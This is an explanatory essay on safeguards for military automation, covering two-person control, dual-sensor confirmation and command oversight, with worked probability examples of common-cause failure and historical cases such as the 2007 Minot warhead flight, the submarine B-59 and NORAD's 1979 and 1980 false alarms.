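# Institutional safeguards for military automation: double verification, command oversight and trained personnel, and their limits

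## Automated command and control and the three safeguards

Command and control means the people, procedures and equipment through which a commander learns what is happening and directs forces. Armed forces began to hand parts of this work to computers in the 1950s, first for air defence, then for warning of missile attack, and more recently for choosing targets. They have tried to control these computers largely through institutional safeguards, which are rules, procedures, roles and training requirements that act through people and organisations rather than through a system's design alone. The three most important are double verification, which requires two people or two information sources to agree before an action goes ahead; command oversight, which gives a responsible officer the authority to permit the use of force and to stop it; and the selection and training of the personnel who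 operate the equipment.

Official definitions of command and control put authority first. NATO's definition, which Trabucco and Larsen quote in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (2025), covers the authority, responsibilities and activities of commanders in directing and coordinating forces. Coakley's definition in *Command and Control for War and Peace*, written for general readers in the early 1990s, is broader. It includes radios and computers as well as the commander's mind, with its training and experience. Coakley warned that the technology can be useless or even harmful if its designers forget the limits of the people who will use it.

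### What the machines do

Computers can do five jobs, in whole or in part, between the first sign of a threat and a shot: detecting an object, identifying it, recommending a response, assigning a weapon to it, and firing. Five systems show how far this automation has gone.

- The SAGE air-defence network, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory designed against Soviet bombers and which became fully operational in 1963, processed radar data and coordinated weapons from centres across North America.
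- Missile warning computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air-defence command, turned data from distant radars and satellites into warnings of attack, as part of a worldwide system that Pearson (2000), in *The World Wide Military Command and Control System*, divides into sensors, command posts, computers and communications networks.
- On US Navy cruisers and destroyers, the Aegis system merges data from several sensors into one track and calculates when and where to intercept, while operators select the weapon, as Watermolen explains in *The shield of the fleet* (2025).
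- The US Army's Patriot system does similar work from the ground against aircraft and missiles, and has an automatic mode in which it fires unless the crew intervenes.
- According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Maven uses AI to label possible targets in drone and satellite imagery and to rank the forces that could strike them, while people validate the labels and order the strikes.

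A standard military model describes decision-making as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Automation has moved fastest in observing and acting. In *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) use this model and expect machines to speed up every step except deciding, which they think will still need human judgment and professional experience. But they acknowledge that if both sides in a war respond almost instantly, there may be hardly any time left for a human decision.

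### In the loop, on the loop

A system with a human in the loop needs a person's approval before it acts, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. If nobody decides in time, only the second system fires.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The US Department of Defense has used almost the same definition since 2012, when the Federation of American Scientists reported the first version of its directive on autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the definition depends on the operator's role and has little to do with the weapon's sophistication. A missile that homes in on a target chosen by a person counts as semi-autonomous, however advanced its guidance. A decision-support system is software that sorts data or recommends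 actions and leaves the formal decision to a person.

An operating rule, as much as the engineering, can decide which of these categories a weapon belongs to, and a commander could change that rule without modifying the hardware. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone that its maker, Anduril, has marketed as having an operator on the loop. But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision on whether to engage, which puts a human in the loop.

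The line between weapon and decision support is also disputed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike should itself count as an autonomous weapon system if no operator has to intervene. That seems a fair reading of a definition based on function, though the article describes such software as coming soon, and Maven still depends on people to order strikes. The official wording may also change. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that key guidance on national security AI will now be reviewed annually.

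Keeping a person in the loop does not guarantee an independent judgment. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, by following wrong advice or by missing what the machine did not flag. Trabucco and Larsen list it among the risks of AI decision support, along with the danger that the volume of data overwhelms human overseers. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting a machine's correct output in favour of one's own worse judgment. Training a crew to avoid one of these errors can easily push it towards the other.

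### Two opposed errors

A crew watching a screen can act wrongly and shoot down an airliner, or fail to act and let a missile through. Every system in this field has to avoid both errors.

In nuclear forces, the problem is called the always/never dilemma. Giles David Arceneaux, of the University of Colorado, describes it as the demand that nuclear weapons always launch when ordered but never without proper authorisation. In a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, the political scientist Scott Sagan concluded that political leaders had asked the US nuclear commands "to do the impossible."

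Guarding against firing on harmless contacts tends to increase the risk of failing to fire on hostile ones, and vice versa. Suppose two checkers, who may be people or sensors, each mistake a harmless contact for a hostile one 10% of the time, and a hostile contact for a harmless one equally often. Suppose their mistakes are also independent. If both must agree before the crew fires, the chance of firing on a harmless contact falls to 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But the chance that at least one checker misses a hostile contact, so that the crew holds fire, is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%. If the crew fires when either checker identifies a contact as hostile, it fails to fire on 1% of hostile contacts and fires on 19% of harmless ones.

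This tendency has exceptions. With three independent checkers of the same quality and a majority vote, both error rates drop to 2.8%. Better sensors also reduce both rates. But the extra checker requires money, people and, above all, time. If the missile arrives while the third checker is still looking, the system has failed to act.

The independence is also easy to lose. A common-cause failure is one fault or false belief that defeats several supposedly independent checks at once. Suppose two checkers must agree, and something such as a bad map or an intelligence report of a coming attack fools both of them on 5% of harmless contacts, while their other mistakes stay independent. Each still has a 10% error rate, so neither looks worse than before. But the chance that both wrongly call a harmless contact hostile is now a little over 5%, five times what the crew believes it to be. Duplicate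 equipment has the same weakness. Each SAGE installation had two computers for redundancy, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*. A second computer protects well against a breakdown in the first, but if both run the same faulty program, both will make the same mistake.

Organisations can reduce one error at the risk of increasing the other by changing who holds authority, as well as by changing their machinery. A government that fears losing contact with its forces can let lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons on their own authority. This makes it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation, but it also lets more people decide whether to use the weapons. Arceneaux argues that states which delegate this authority early in a crisis endanger strategic stability, the ability to get through a confrontation without escalating to nuclear use.

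### One contact, from radar to launch

*MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification for ship manuals, divides air defence into detection, tracking and identification, threat evaluation and weapon pairing, engagement, and engagement assessment. A hypothetical missile battery on land, working through the same stages to protect a port, shows where the safeguards act.

A crew defending a port detects an object on its radar 90 km away, flying straight at the port at 300 metres per second. The crew wants to hit it at least 15 km out. The object will reach that distance in 250 seconds, and an interceptor that averages 1,000 metres per second needs 15 seconds to get there, so the crew has 235 seconds to launch.

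At the detection stage, the radar picks up waves, birds and rain as well as aircraft. Software discards echoes below a set strength. The engineers who chose that threshold have already balanced missed targets against false alarms, and no one on shift takes part in that decision. If the software discards the echo of a real missile, none of the three safeguards will be applied to it.

**Tracking, to 10 seconds.** The computer joins successive echoes into a track with a position, height, course and speed, and a symbol appears on the screen. Double verification is possible at this point if a second sensor, such as an infrared camera on the headland, picks up the same object. The check assumes that the two sensors fail for different reasons and that someone can still tell their readings apart. If software merges both feeds before anyone sees them, the operator sees a single symbol, and an error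 in the merging program corrupts the data from both sensors.

Identification lasts until the 70-second mark. The system sends a coded radio query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and compares the track with civil flight plans. It gets no answer and finds no match, so it proposes the label "hostile". Training has most of its effect at this stage. A good operator knows that a silent aircraft may have a broken transponder, and tries to reach it by voice radio. A second operator reviews the evidence separately, so double verification applies here too, this time by people. Both operators need to know how often the label is wrong, and they can know that only if the software behaves as it did in their exercises.

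During threat evaluation and weapon pairing, which runs to 80 seconds, the computer ranks the object against everything else in the sky and recommends a launcher. Formally this is only advice, but in practice the ranking also influences what the crew pays attention to. On a busy day, the crew may never look at a contact near the bottom of the list.

In the authorisation stage, which runs to 150 seconds, the battery commander checks the displayed picture against the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when the crew may use force, and calls a higher headquarters. This command oversight works only if the display is accurate, the communications work, and the machine waits for the answer.

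**Engagement and assessment.** The commander gives permission and an operator fires. Two-person control requires every critical act to involve a second qualified person who can detect and stop an error, so a colleague must confirm the launch. The computer calculates the point of interception and guides the missile. The crew must then judge whether the missile hit and whether to fire again.

All this takes about 160 seconds, which leaves 75 to spare. If the same object flies low, the radar first detects it over the horizon at 30 km. It will reach the 15 km line in 50 seconds, and the crew has 35 seconds to launch, which is not enough time to finish identifying it. The commander can drop the voice call and the second operator, get permission in advance, or switch the battery to a mode in which it fires unless someone objects. Each option improves protection against the missile but increases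 the risk to an airliner.

### What the safeguards take for granted

All three safeguards rest on the assumption that the machine is a tool with stable behaviour, whose output a person can judge in time. They also depend on testers finding most of the faults, operators recognising the rest, and the machine stopping when a person tells it to. The tool doesn't have to be perfect, and the Pentagon's 2012 directive listed software errors, malfunctions, lost communications and enemy cyberattacks among the possible causes of failure.

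Current US rules, as summarised by the Congressional Research Service, require that operators and commanders be trained to understand what a system's autonomy can and cannot do, and that trained operators find its interface easy to understand. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its commander intended must break off or request further input. These requirements are sensible, but even trained personnel can judge the output only if the screen shows reasons they can weigh. Trabucco and Larsen are concerned that proprietary "black box" models will not provide such reasons. An officer who sees only the word "hostile" and a confidence score can accept or reject the classification, but has little to check it against.

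Stability matters most for training. Nicholas Fronzo, who directs the Aegis programme at a Navy laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, told Watermolen that the testers report known defects to the fleet so that crews can work around them. This is good practice, but it depends on the defects staying the same after testing. The US directive addresses this by requiring new tests after any change to a system's operating state, including changes from machine learning. This is manageable for a radar program with occasional software updates. A system that kept learning in service would need repeated retesting, and between tests its crew would be working with a machine that differed from the one they had trained on.

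## Two people must agree

Two-person control is older than military computing. In 1855 a British railway carried gold from London towards Paris in safes with two locks. The railway kept one key in London and the other in the port of Folkestone, so that nobody could open the safes on the train. Thieves still took the gold. According to Pedersen (2017), in *Two-Person Control*, a history for the US weapons laboratory Sandia, a railway employee gave them a wax impression of the London key, and they copied the other after finding it in an unlocked cupboard. American banks had a milder version of the problem with safe-deposit boxes. In 1904 a committee of bankers complained that attendants often handled both keys themselves, sometimes with the customer out of sight.

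In the early 1960s, a single person was often the only check on a nuclear weapon. Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* quotes Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, on airfields in Germany and Turkey, where allied pilots sat in aircraft loaded with US nuclear weapons. The only evidence of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the sentry at the German airfield said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission, Agnew, a visiting weapons scientist, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

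In June 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for the weapons assigned to NATO. The first aim on Wiesner's list was to protect the weapons from "an individual psychotic", and another was to stop US or allied troops from using them without authority in a crisis. Some of the locks required two people to each set half the code, so that neither knew all of it. Kennedy issued the order four months before the Cuban missile crisis, although Anderson presents it as a response to the crisis.

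The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its 2020 handbook on nuclear weapons, calls the two-person rule the most important part of procedural security. At least two people must be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon. Each must have passed a reliability screening, know the task and be able to detect a wrong or unauthorised act. Pedersen did not find the last requirement in a 1979 Navy report, but it appears in Air Force instructions that go back to at least 1993. It is an important addition because someone who doesn't understand the work can't check it.

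In its manual on nuclear weapon safety, the Department of Defense (1996) defined "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an unwanted event, and added that the word did not imply absolute assurance.

### Launching a land-based missile

Pairs of officers in underground launch centres control US land-based missiles, which are kept in silos. Only the president can authorise the use of US nuclear weapons, and the order reaches the crew as a coded message. The officers must establish that the order is genuine before acting on it.

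Anderson gives a toy version of such a code. A commander and a subordinate agree in secret that an even number means "attack Russia", an odd number means "attack China", and every genuine three-digit message leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 337. The number 686 is then a valid order to attack Russia, because 686 = 2 × 337 + 12, and 349 is a valid order to attack China. An enemy who knows the scheme but not the secret has only about a 1 in 337 chance of sending a number the subordinate will accept. But an enemy who intercepts one valid message can add or subtract 337 to switch the target from one country to the other. A real code must therefore also ensure that seeing one valid order does not help anyone forge another.

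According to the Department of Defense, a missile crew cannot launch without a code that comes from outside the launch centre. The code arrives in the message, so two officers who conspired with each other would still lack it.

Each officer then turns a key. On the Titan II, a US missile retired in the 1980s, the officers had to turn their keys at the same time, and the switches were too far apart for one person to reach both (Wellerstein, 2018, *Two-man rule*). This separation made it much harder for one officer to overpower the other and launch alone.

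On the Minuteman, the current US land-based missile, the two keys in one launch centre produce a single vote. An immediate launch takes votes from two centres, so four officers have to act. But if an attack had already destroyed the other centres, this requirement would block a launch the president had ordered. The designers therefore allowed a single vote to start a timer. When it runs out, the missiles launch unless another centre has cancelled the vote. A second crew must therefore approve an immediate launch (in the loop) but can only cancel a delayed one (on the loop).

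Missile submarines have relied more on requiring many people to take part in a launch. According to a Brookings Institution study that Pedersen cites, this was why their weapons had no coded locks in 1987. The whole crew heard that an order had come in, and two teams of officers verified it. Neither team included the captain, the navigator or the weapons officers. Crew members with no part in the launch sequence held the keys until the teams had finished. By 2020, crews also needed a code from outside the vessel to launch.

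These procedures protect well against a lone insider and against slips, such as misreading one character of the order. They protect much less well against an order that is authentic but mistaken, because the officers can use the code to check who sent the order but not whether the sender was right. If a president ordered a launch because of a false warning, the code would be valid and both officers would turn their keys, as their training requires.

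A two-person rule also fails when both people share a false belief. In 1994 a US fighter pilot misidentified two friendly Black Hawk helicopters, a second pilot did not correct the error, and they shot both down. Coercing both people can also defeat the rule. In 2004 a gang in Northern Ireland seized the families of two bank officials who held keys to the same vault, and the two men helped the gang steal £26.5 million. Pedersen found that in this robbery and a 1983 gold theft near Heathrow, the criminals singled out the people who had access and threatened them together.

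### How much a second person adds

Suppose each of two checkers misses 1 bad action in 100. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same bad action 1 time in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01), so in theory the second checker cuts the number of missed bad actions by a factor of 100.

Now suppose that 10% of each checker's misses have a common cause, such as a wrong entry in the work schedule that both consult. Let *m* be the rate at which each checker misses bad actions, and *s* the share of those misses with a common cause. The chance that both miss is approximately:

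*s* × *m* + ((1 − *s*) × *m*)²

With *m* = 0.01 and *s* = 0.1, this gives 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 in 925. The pair is about nine times better than one person but about eleven times worse than two independent checkers would be. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the first term, which more checkers cannot reduce if the same cause affects them too. A third equally careful checker would only improve the rate to about 1 in 999. The same limit applies to sensors and to AI models that check each other's work.

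The second checker can also change how the first behaves. Suppose each relaxes because the other is there and misses 10% of bad actions, with a tenth of those misses due to causes common to both. The chance that both miss is then 0.1 × 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1)², or about 1.8%, while one careful person working alone would miss only 1%. The pair does worse than that person once each checker's miss rate passes about 6.5%. Even with no common causes, two checkers who each miss 10% would only match the careful person.

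The 10% figures are illustrative, and real crews might share far fewer of their misses, or far more.

### Two people at one screen

Flight simulator experiments give some idea of how much a second person helps when both people rely on the same automation. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a simulation in which 48 students flew alone and another 96 flew in pairs. The pilot used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and also had to respond to gauges and a map. An automated aid announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told everyone that the gauges and map were always right, and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect. The aid then failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

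The pairs did no better than the individuals on either type of error. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the screen.

A miss rate of 1.85 in six is about 31%. If lone students missed that many events, and partners noticed events independently, the pairs should have missed only about 10%. An experiment of this size would probably have shown such a large difference, though it might not have shown a small one. A likely explanation is that both partners relied on the aid to catch events. In a companion experiment with 80 students flying alone, those with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed only 0.18. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for the others.

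The pairs were only a rough model of a launch crew. The co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to work through while monitoring the display. Only the pilot could press the buttons, so the co-pilot could speak up but had no veto. The participants were also students with a few minutes of practice. A parallel NASA study also found automation bias in two-person crews of professional pilots, but it had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it could not measure what the second pilot contributed.

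Training reduced one type of error, following wrong instructions. Students whose instructors explained automation bias and how to avoid it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, against 3.84 for those with ordinary training. Simply telling students that they must verify the aid's advice had no reliable effect, and neither did showing the word "Verify" on the screen. None of this reduced the number of missed events, a result that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reported in their 2000 journal article. This is understandable, because a crew can check a wrong instruction but has no prompt to look when an alert is missing.

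### Sagan's case against adding people

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear facilities. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that adding guards could make the facilities less secure. His argument applies to almost any arrangement in which people back each other up.

An added component can introduce a new common-cause failure. Sagan gives the example of aircraft engines in a passage reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. An extra engine can keep a plane in the air when the others stop, but it can also explode and destroy them. Boeing weighed these risks for its 777 and concluded that two engines were safer than three or more. An extra guard carries a similar risk because he may be working for the attackers.

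People also differ from engines in knowing that they have a backup. Sagan calls the result social shirking, in which each person does less because they expect someone else to make up for it. He adds that organisations may respond to better protection by taking bigger risks, and gives the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 as an example. Managers who had wanted to postpone the launch in freezing weather changed their minds when an official reminded them that each critical joint had a second rubber seal, but the cold had impaired both seals.

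In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), Norman also described workers who bypass a safety measure because it gets in the way of the job, for example by propping open locked doors or writing down passwords. He thought the most dedicated staff were the most likely to do this, and doubted that more training would stop them.

Sagan's argument relied on effects that nobody had measured. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards influence each other but showed that the result depends heavily on the assumed numbers. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn found it more plausible that each additional guard would multiply everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, in which case the force's effectiveness never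 falls to zero. With a multiplier of 0.95, the force's effectiveness soon approaches 100%.

Even Sagan's harsher assumption supports having a second person. If guards otherwise succeed or fail independently, one guard stops 75% of attacks, while two guards who each stop 60% together stop 84%. Adding a third guard begins to reduce that protection. With Bunn's multipliers, the figures for two guards are about 87% and 92%. Bunn also pointed out that a small force may not have enough people for a two-person rule, and that Russia's nuclear weapon guards use a three-person rule.

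Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's ideas on a computer in *How a System Backfires*, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Adding guards could make security worse through common-cause failures, and shirking wasted effort and aggravated the problem. Such a simulation tests whether the reasoning is consistent, but it cannot show how much real guards shirk. Bunn suggested measuring this in the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage, using teams independent of the guards.

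### Six warheads from Minot to Barksdale

On 30 August 2007 (31 August in some accounts), a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under one wing. Nobody on board or at either base knew the warheads were there. The plane was supposed to carry twelve disarmed missiles, six on each of two pylons.

The error began when staff at Minot replaced one of the scheduled pylons with another whose components were closer to expiry, according to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008). They updated the movement plan but not the internal documents that crews used for daily work. Those documents still listed the original pylon, and nobody had removed its warheads.

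A series of checks should then have caught the mistake:

- **Labels.** Crews had once marked disarmed missiles with placards on several sides of the pylon and orange cones around it. At Minot this had dwindled to a single sheet of paper. Spencer, Ludin and Nelson (2012), in *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons*, report that only one of the two trailers had a sign saying it was ready for the flight.
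- **The storage crew.** Before anything else happened in the building, this crew should have spent about 45 minutes verifying the status of every weapon. It did not do so properly, and others were already hitching up the trailer.
- **The convoy crew.** The people towing the missiles should have verified the payloads themselves, which meant looking through a small window in each missile. They did not.
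- **The control centre.** According to Anderson, the driver called in the missiles' identification numbers, but nobody at the other end checked them.
- **The crew chief.** The head of the aircraft's ground crew signed for the missiles without checking them. The Defense Science Board counts this as a breach of procedure. Spencer and colleagues found no technical order requiring the check on a flight that everyone believed to be non-nuclear, and note that the chief had no training in nuclear weapons.
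- **The loading crew.** This crew did not check the missiles' status either. Spencer and colleagues found that someone had removed this step from the loading checklist during the previous ten years.
- **The aircrew.** Two navigators should have inspected every missile. Only one made an inspection, and he looked at a single missile on the disarmed pylon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* describes this as the last chance to spot the error before take-off.

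The aircraft then stood unguarded at Barksdale for nine hours. The crew that came to collect the missiles followed its checklist, looked through the windows and found the warheads.

When five people check in turn and each misses a mistake 1 time in 10, the formula above puts the chance that all five miss it at about 1 in 100 if just 10% of their misses have a common cause. Anderson uses the Minot case to challenge the calculation that multiplies the five individual chances and gets 1 in 100,000. At Minot, the common cause was the belief that the missiles were disarmed. Each crew believed this before it reached the pylon, and each could be reassured that another crew had just handed the missiles over.

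Shirking probably contributed, but so did a long loosening of the rules. Crews had once signed for each weapon by serial number whenever it changed hands. The Air Force had dropped this practice for bomber weapons but kept it for the warheads of land-based missiles. It had also lifted its ban on storing nuclear and non-nuclear missiles together. Some of the other crews interviewed by the Defense Science Board did not think that the instruction to "verify" a payload meant physically looking at it. The changes sped up the work, much as Norman would have expected, and inspectors failed to notice them.

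Some safeguards held in the Minot incident. A bomber crew cannot use nuclear weapons without an authorisation code from outside, and nobody sent one. One crew that followed the ordinary procedure was also enough to end the incident. The Defense Science Board noted that US nuclear forces had performed with the necessary competence for decades, and recommended restoring the old signatures and storing nuclear missiles separately. The US Air Force's *Blue Ribbon Review Report on the 2007 Minot Incident* (2008) judged its nuclear safety and security "sound, but needs strengthening". Three and a half years after the flight, the board's follow-up review found progress as well as serious remaining problems, as Kristensen reported in *Defense Science Board*. It also recommended fewer inspections, which is consistent with Sagan's warning that more checking does not always make a system safer, though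 surprising after an incident that inspectors had failed to foresee.

### The Soviet submarine B-59

The best-known case of a second person preventing nuclear use comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, a US aircraft carrier and 11 destroyers hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 dropped practice depth charges to force it to the surface. In Anderson's account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at the carrier. All three senior officers on board had to agree to fire, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. The submarine later surfaced and went home.

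If this account is accurate, the consent rule worked under conditions that made it more likely that both men would make the same mistake. Arkhipov was in the same submarine as Savitsky, the captain, heard the same explosions and was equally cut off from Moscow. He had almost the same information, but he drew a different conclusion and had the standing to insist on it.

The evidence is weaker than Anderson's account suggests. The dramatic version depends largely on the recollections of Vadim Orlov, a communications intelligence officer aboard B-59, which became widely known only around the crisis's fortieth anniversary in 2002. Other veterans of the operation have doubted that Savitsky came so close to firing. It is also unclear whether Soviet rules formally required three officers to agree, or whether Arkhipov had a say because he was the brigade's chief of staff and happened to be travelling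 on that submarine. In the second case, the presence of a senior colleague restrained Savitsky, and a submarine without such a passenger would have had one fewer person to object.

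## Two independent sensors must agree

On B-59, Savitsky and Arkhipov drew different conclusions from the same explosions. Officers who watch for missile attack try instead to get two kinds of evidence. Under a rule called dual phenomenology, two sensor types that rely on different physical effects must both confirm an attack warning, so that whatever fools one is unlikely to fool the other. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater 1980), a report by two US senators, treats this rule as a basic feature of the American system. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars later detect the missile itself. Sunlight on a cloud can resemble a rocket motor, but a radar will not track it as a missile. The moon returns a radar echo, but it produces no exhaust heat for the satellites to detect.

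### From launch to conference

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) lists when each sensor can contribute. Hart and Goldwater describe the sequence for submarine-launched missiles, which can arrive much sooner.

| Time after launch | Land-based missile | Submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
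| Seconds | Satellite detects the heat | Satellite detects the heat |
| A few minutes | Processed satellite data reach command posts | Coastal radar detects the missile |
| About 15 minutes | Radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain detect the missile | The missile may already have landed |
| About 30 minutes | Impact | |

For roughly the first half of a land-based missile's flight, officers have only satellite data. Once radar confirms the attack, about 15 minutes remain to consult the president, reach a decision and send orders. A submarine launch leaves far less time. In October 1979 a radar on the US west coast mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine missile off Oregon, and the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, a White House military aide, at four in the morning. Odom later wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel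 Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

In 1980 four command posts compared the evidence: NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre, its alternate in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and the newest coastal radars sent data directly to all four. The other radars sent data only to NORAD, which analysed it and passed on the results.

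Any ambiguous detection led to a Missile Display Conference among duty officers. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, NORAD's command director called the sensor sites at the same time. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a Threat Assessment Conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The last step was a Missile Attack Conference, which included the president.

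Very few detections led to higher-level conferences. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Hart and Goldwater count four Threat Assessment Conferences in that period, and no Missile Attack Conference had ever taken place.

### What a second alarm is worth

Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in a million. Each sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. These numbers are only illustrative. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is real:

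(0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.1%

In a million days there would be about one attack and about 1,000 false alarms, so a single alarm is almost certainly false, even from a very good sensor. If a second sensor with independent errors also gives an alarm, the chance of an attack rises to about 50%. This is because both sensors would give a false alarm together only once in a million days, about as often as an attack.

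If 10% of the first sensor's false alarms also trigger the second, false double alarms occur on about 101 days in a million, or once every 27 years instead of once every 2,700. When both sensors give an alarm, the chance of an attack is then only about 1%. This is common-cause failure, which also weakens two-person control.

In a crisis, officers have reason to think an attack is more likely before any alarm sounds, and this changes the calculation. The table compares the example with a crisis in which officers put the daily chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000.

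| Evidence | Calm: 1 in 1,000,000 | Crisis: 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, second sensor cannot report yet | 0.1% | 50% |
| Two alarms, independent errors | 50% | 99.9% |
| Two alarms, 10% shared errors | 1% | 91% |
| One alarm, second sensor working but silent | 0.001% | 1% |

The sensors give false alarms just as often in a crisis. But officers who would rightly doubt a double alarm on a quiet day will now find it nearly conclusive, and if they have overestimated the danger, they will be far too confident that the attack is real. Even in a crisis, a silent second sensor is strong evidence against an attack if it could have detected the missiles by then.

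It is hard to predict how often real sensors will share errors. Borning doubted that designers of very complex systems could identify every way supposedly independent parts might fail together, and cited the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single cable fire in 1975 disabled many backup safety systems. A computer's estimate of its own certainty doesn't help if it rests on the same mistake. On 5 October 1960, NORAD's warning system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty after a new radar in Greenland detected the rising moon. Nobody had thought of the moon when specifying the system's behavior, and there were no warning satellites yet to check the radar against.

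### Exercise data at NORAD, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet missile attack because data from a test scenario had entered the live warning system. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in a memorandum that NORAD's display had shown more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, *NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing.

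According to Brown, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed contradictions within a minute, and a Threat Assessment Conference dismissed the apparent attack in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes as the time between the test data appearing and NORAD's assessment that there was no attack.

By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president. Sources disagree about whether nuclear forces went on increased alert. Brown wrote that none had, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown wrote his memorandum that same month and had access to the command's own records, though he had an interest in reassuring the president.

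The press reported that a technician had caused the alarm by loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion and says that NORAD had been running test software on its warning computers when the simulated attack somehow moved to the live displays. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but was refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force installed an off-site test facility for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

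Neither type of sensor gave a false alarm that day. The error arose in the computers between the sensors and the screens, and dual phenomenology alone does not protect against errors there. Officers saved the situation because they could check the data behind the computer's summary. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that they reviewed the raw satellite data and checked with the radar sites.

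### A failed chip, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. in Washington on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and the number soon jumped to 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. His instructions at the time were to do this on any indication of an attack, so that the bombers could escape if it was real. Borning puts the number of B-52 crews at about 100.

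According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles six minutes after the first false display. Six minutes later, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles, and then 220 that had supposedly already landed. NORAD's display showed none of these missiles.

Officers had three reasons to disbelieve the warning: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern of attack, and the command posts were seeing different things. According to Brown's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), they recognised the error within two or three minutes, but the alert lasted 33 minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. The conference set off precautions in the Pacific, where an airborne command post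 took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat. Borning says officers cancelled the alert after three minutes and 12 seconds, but Brown's minute-by-minute account is probably the better guide to its full length.

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false warning. To test its communication lines, NORAD continuously sent the other command posts messages in the same format as a real attack warning, but with the number of missiles set to zero. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. The messages had none of the standard checks that detect such errors, and NORAD's staff had no display of the outgoing messages. NORAD's own screen received data by another route, so it showed no attack.

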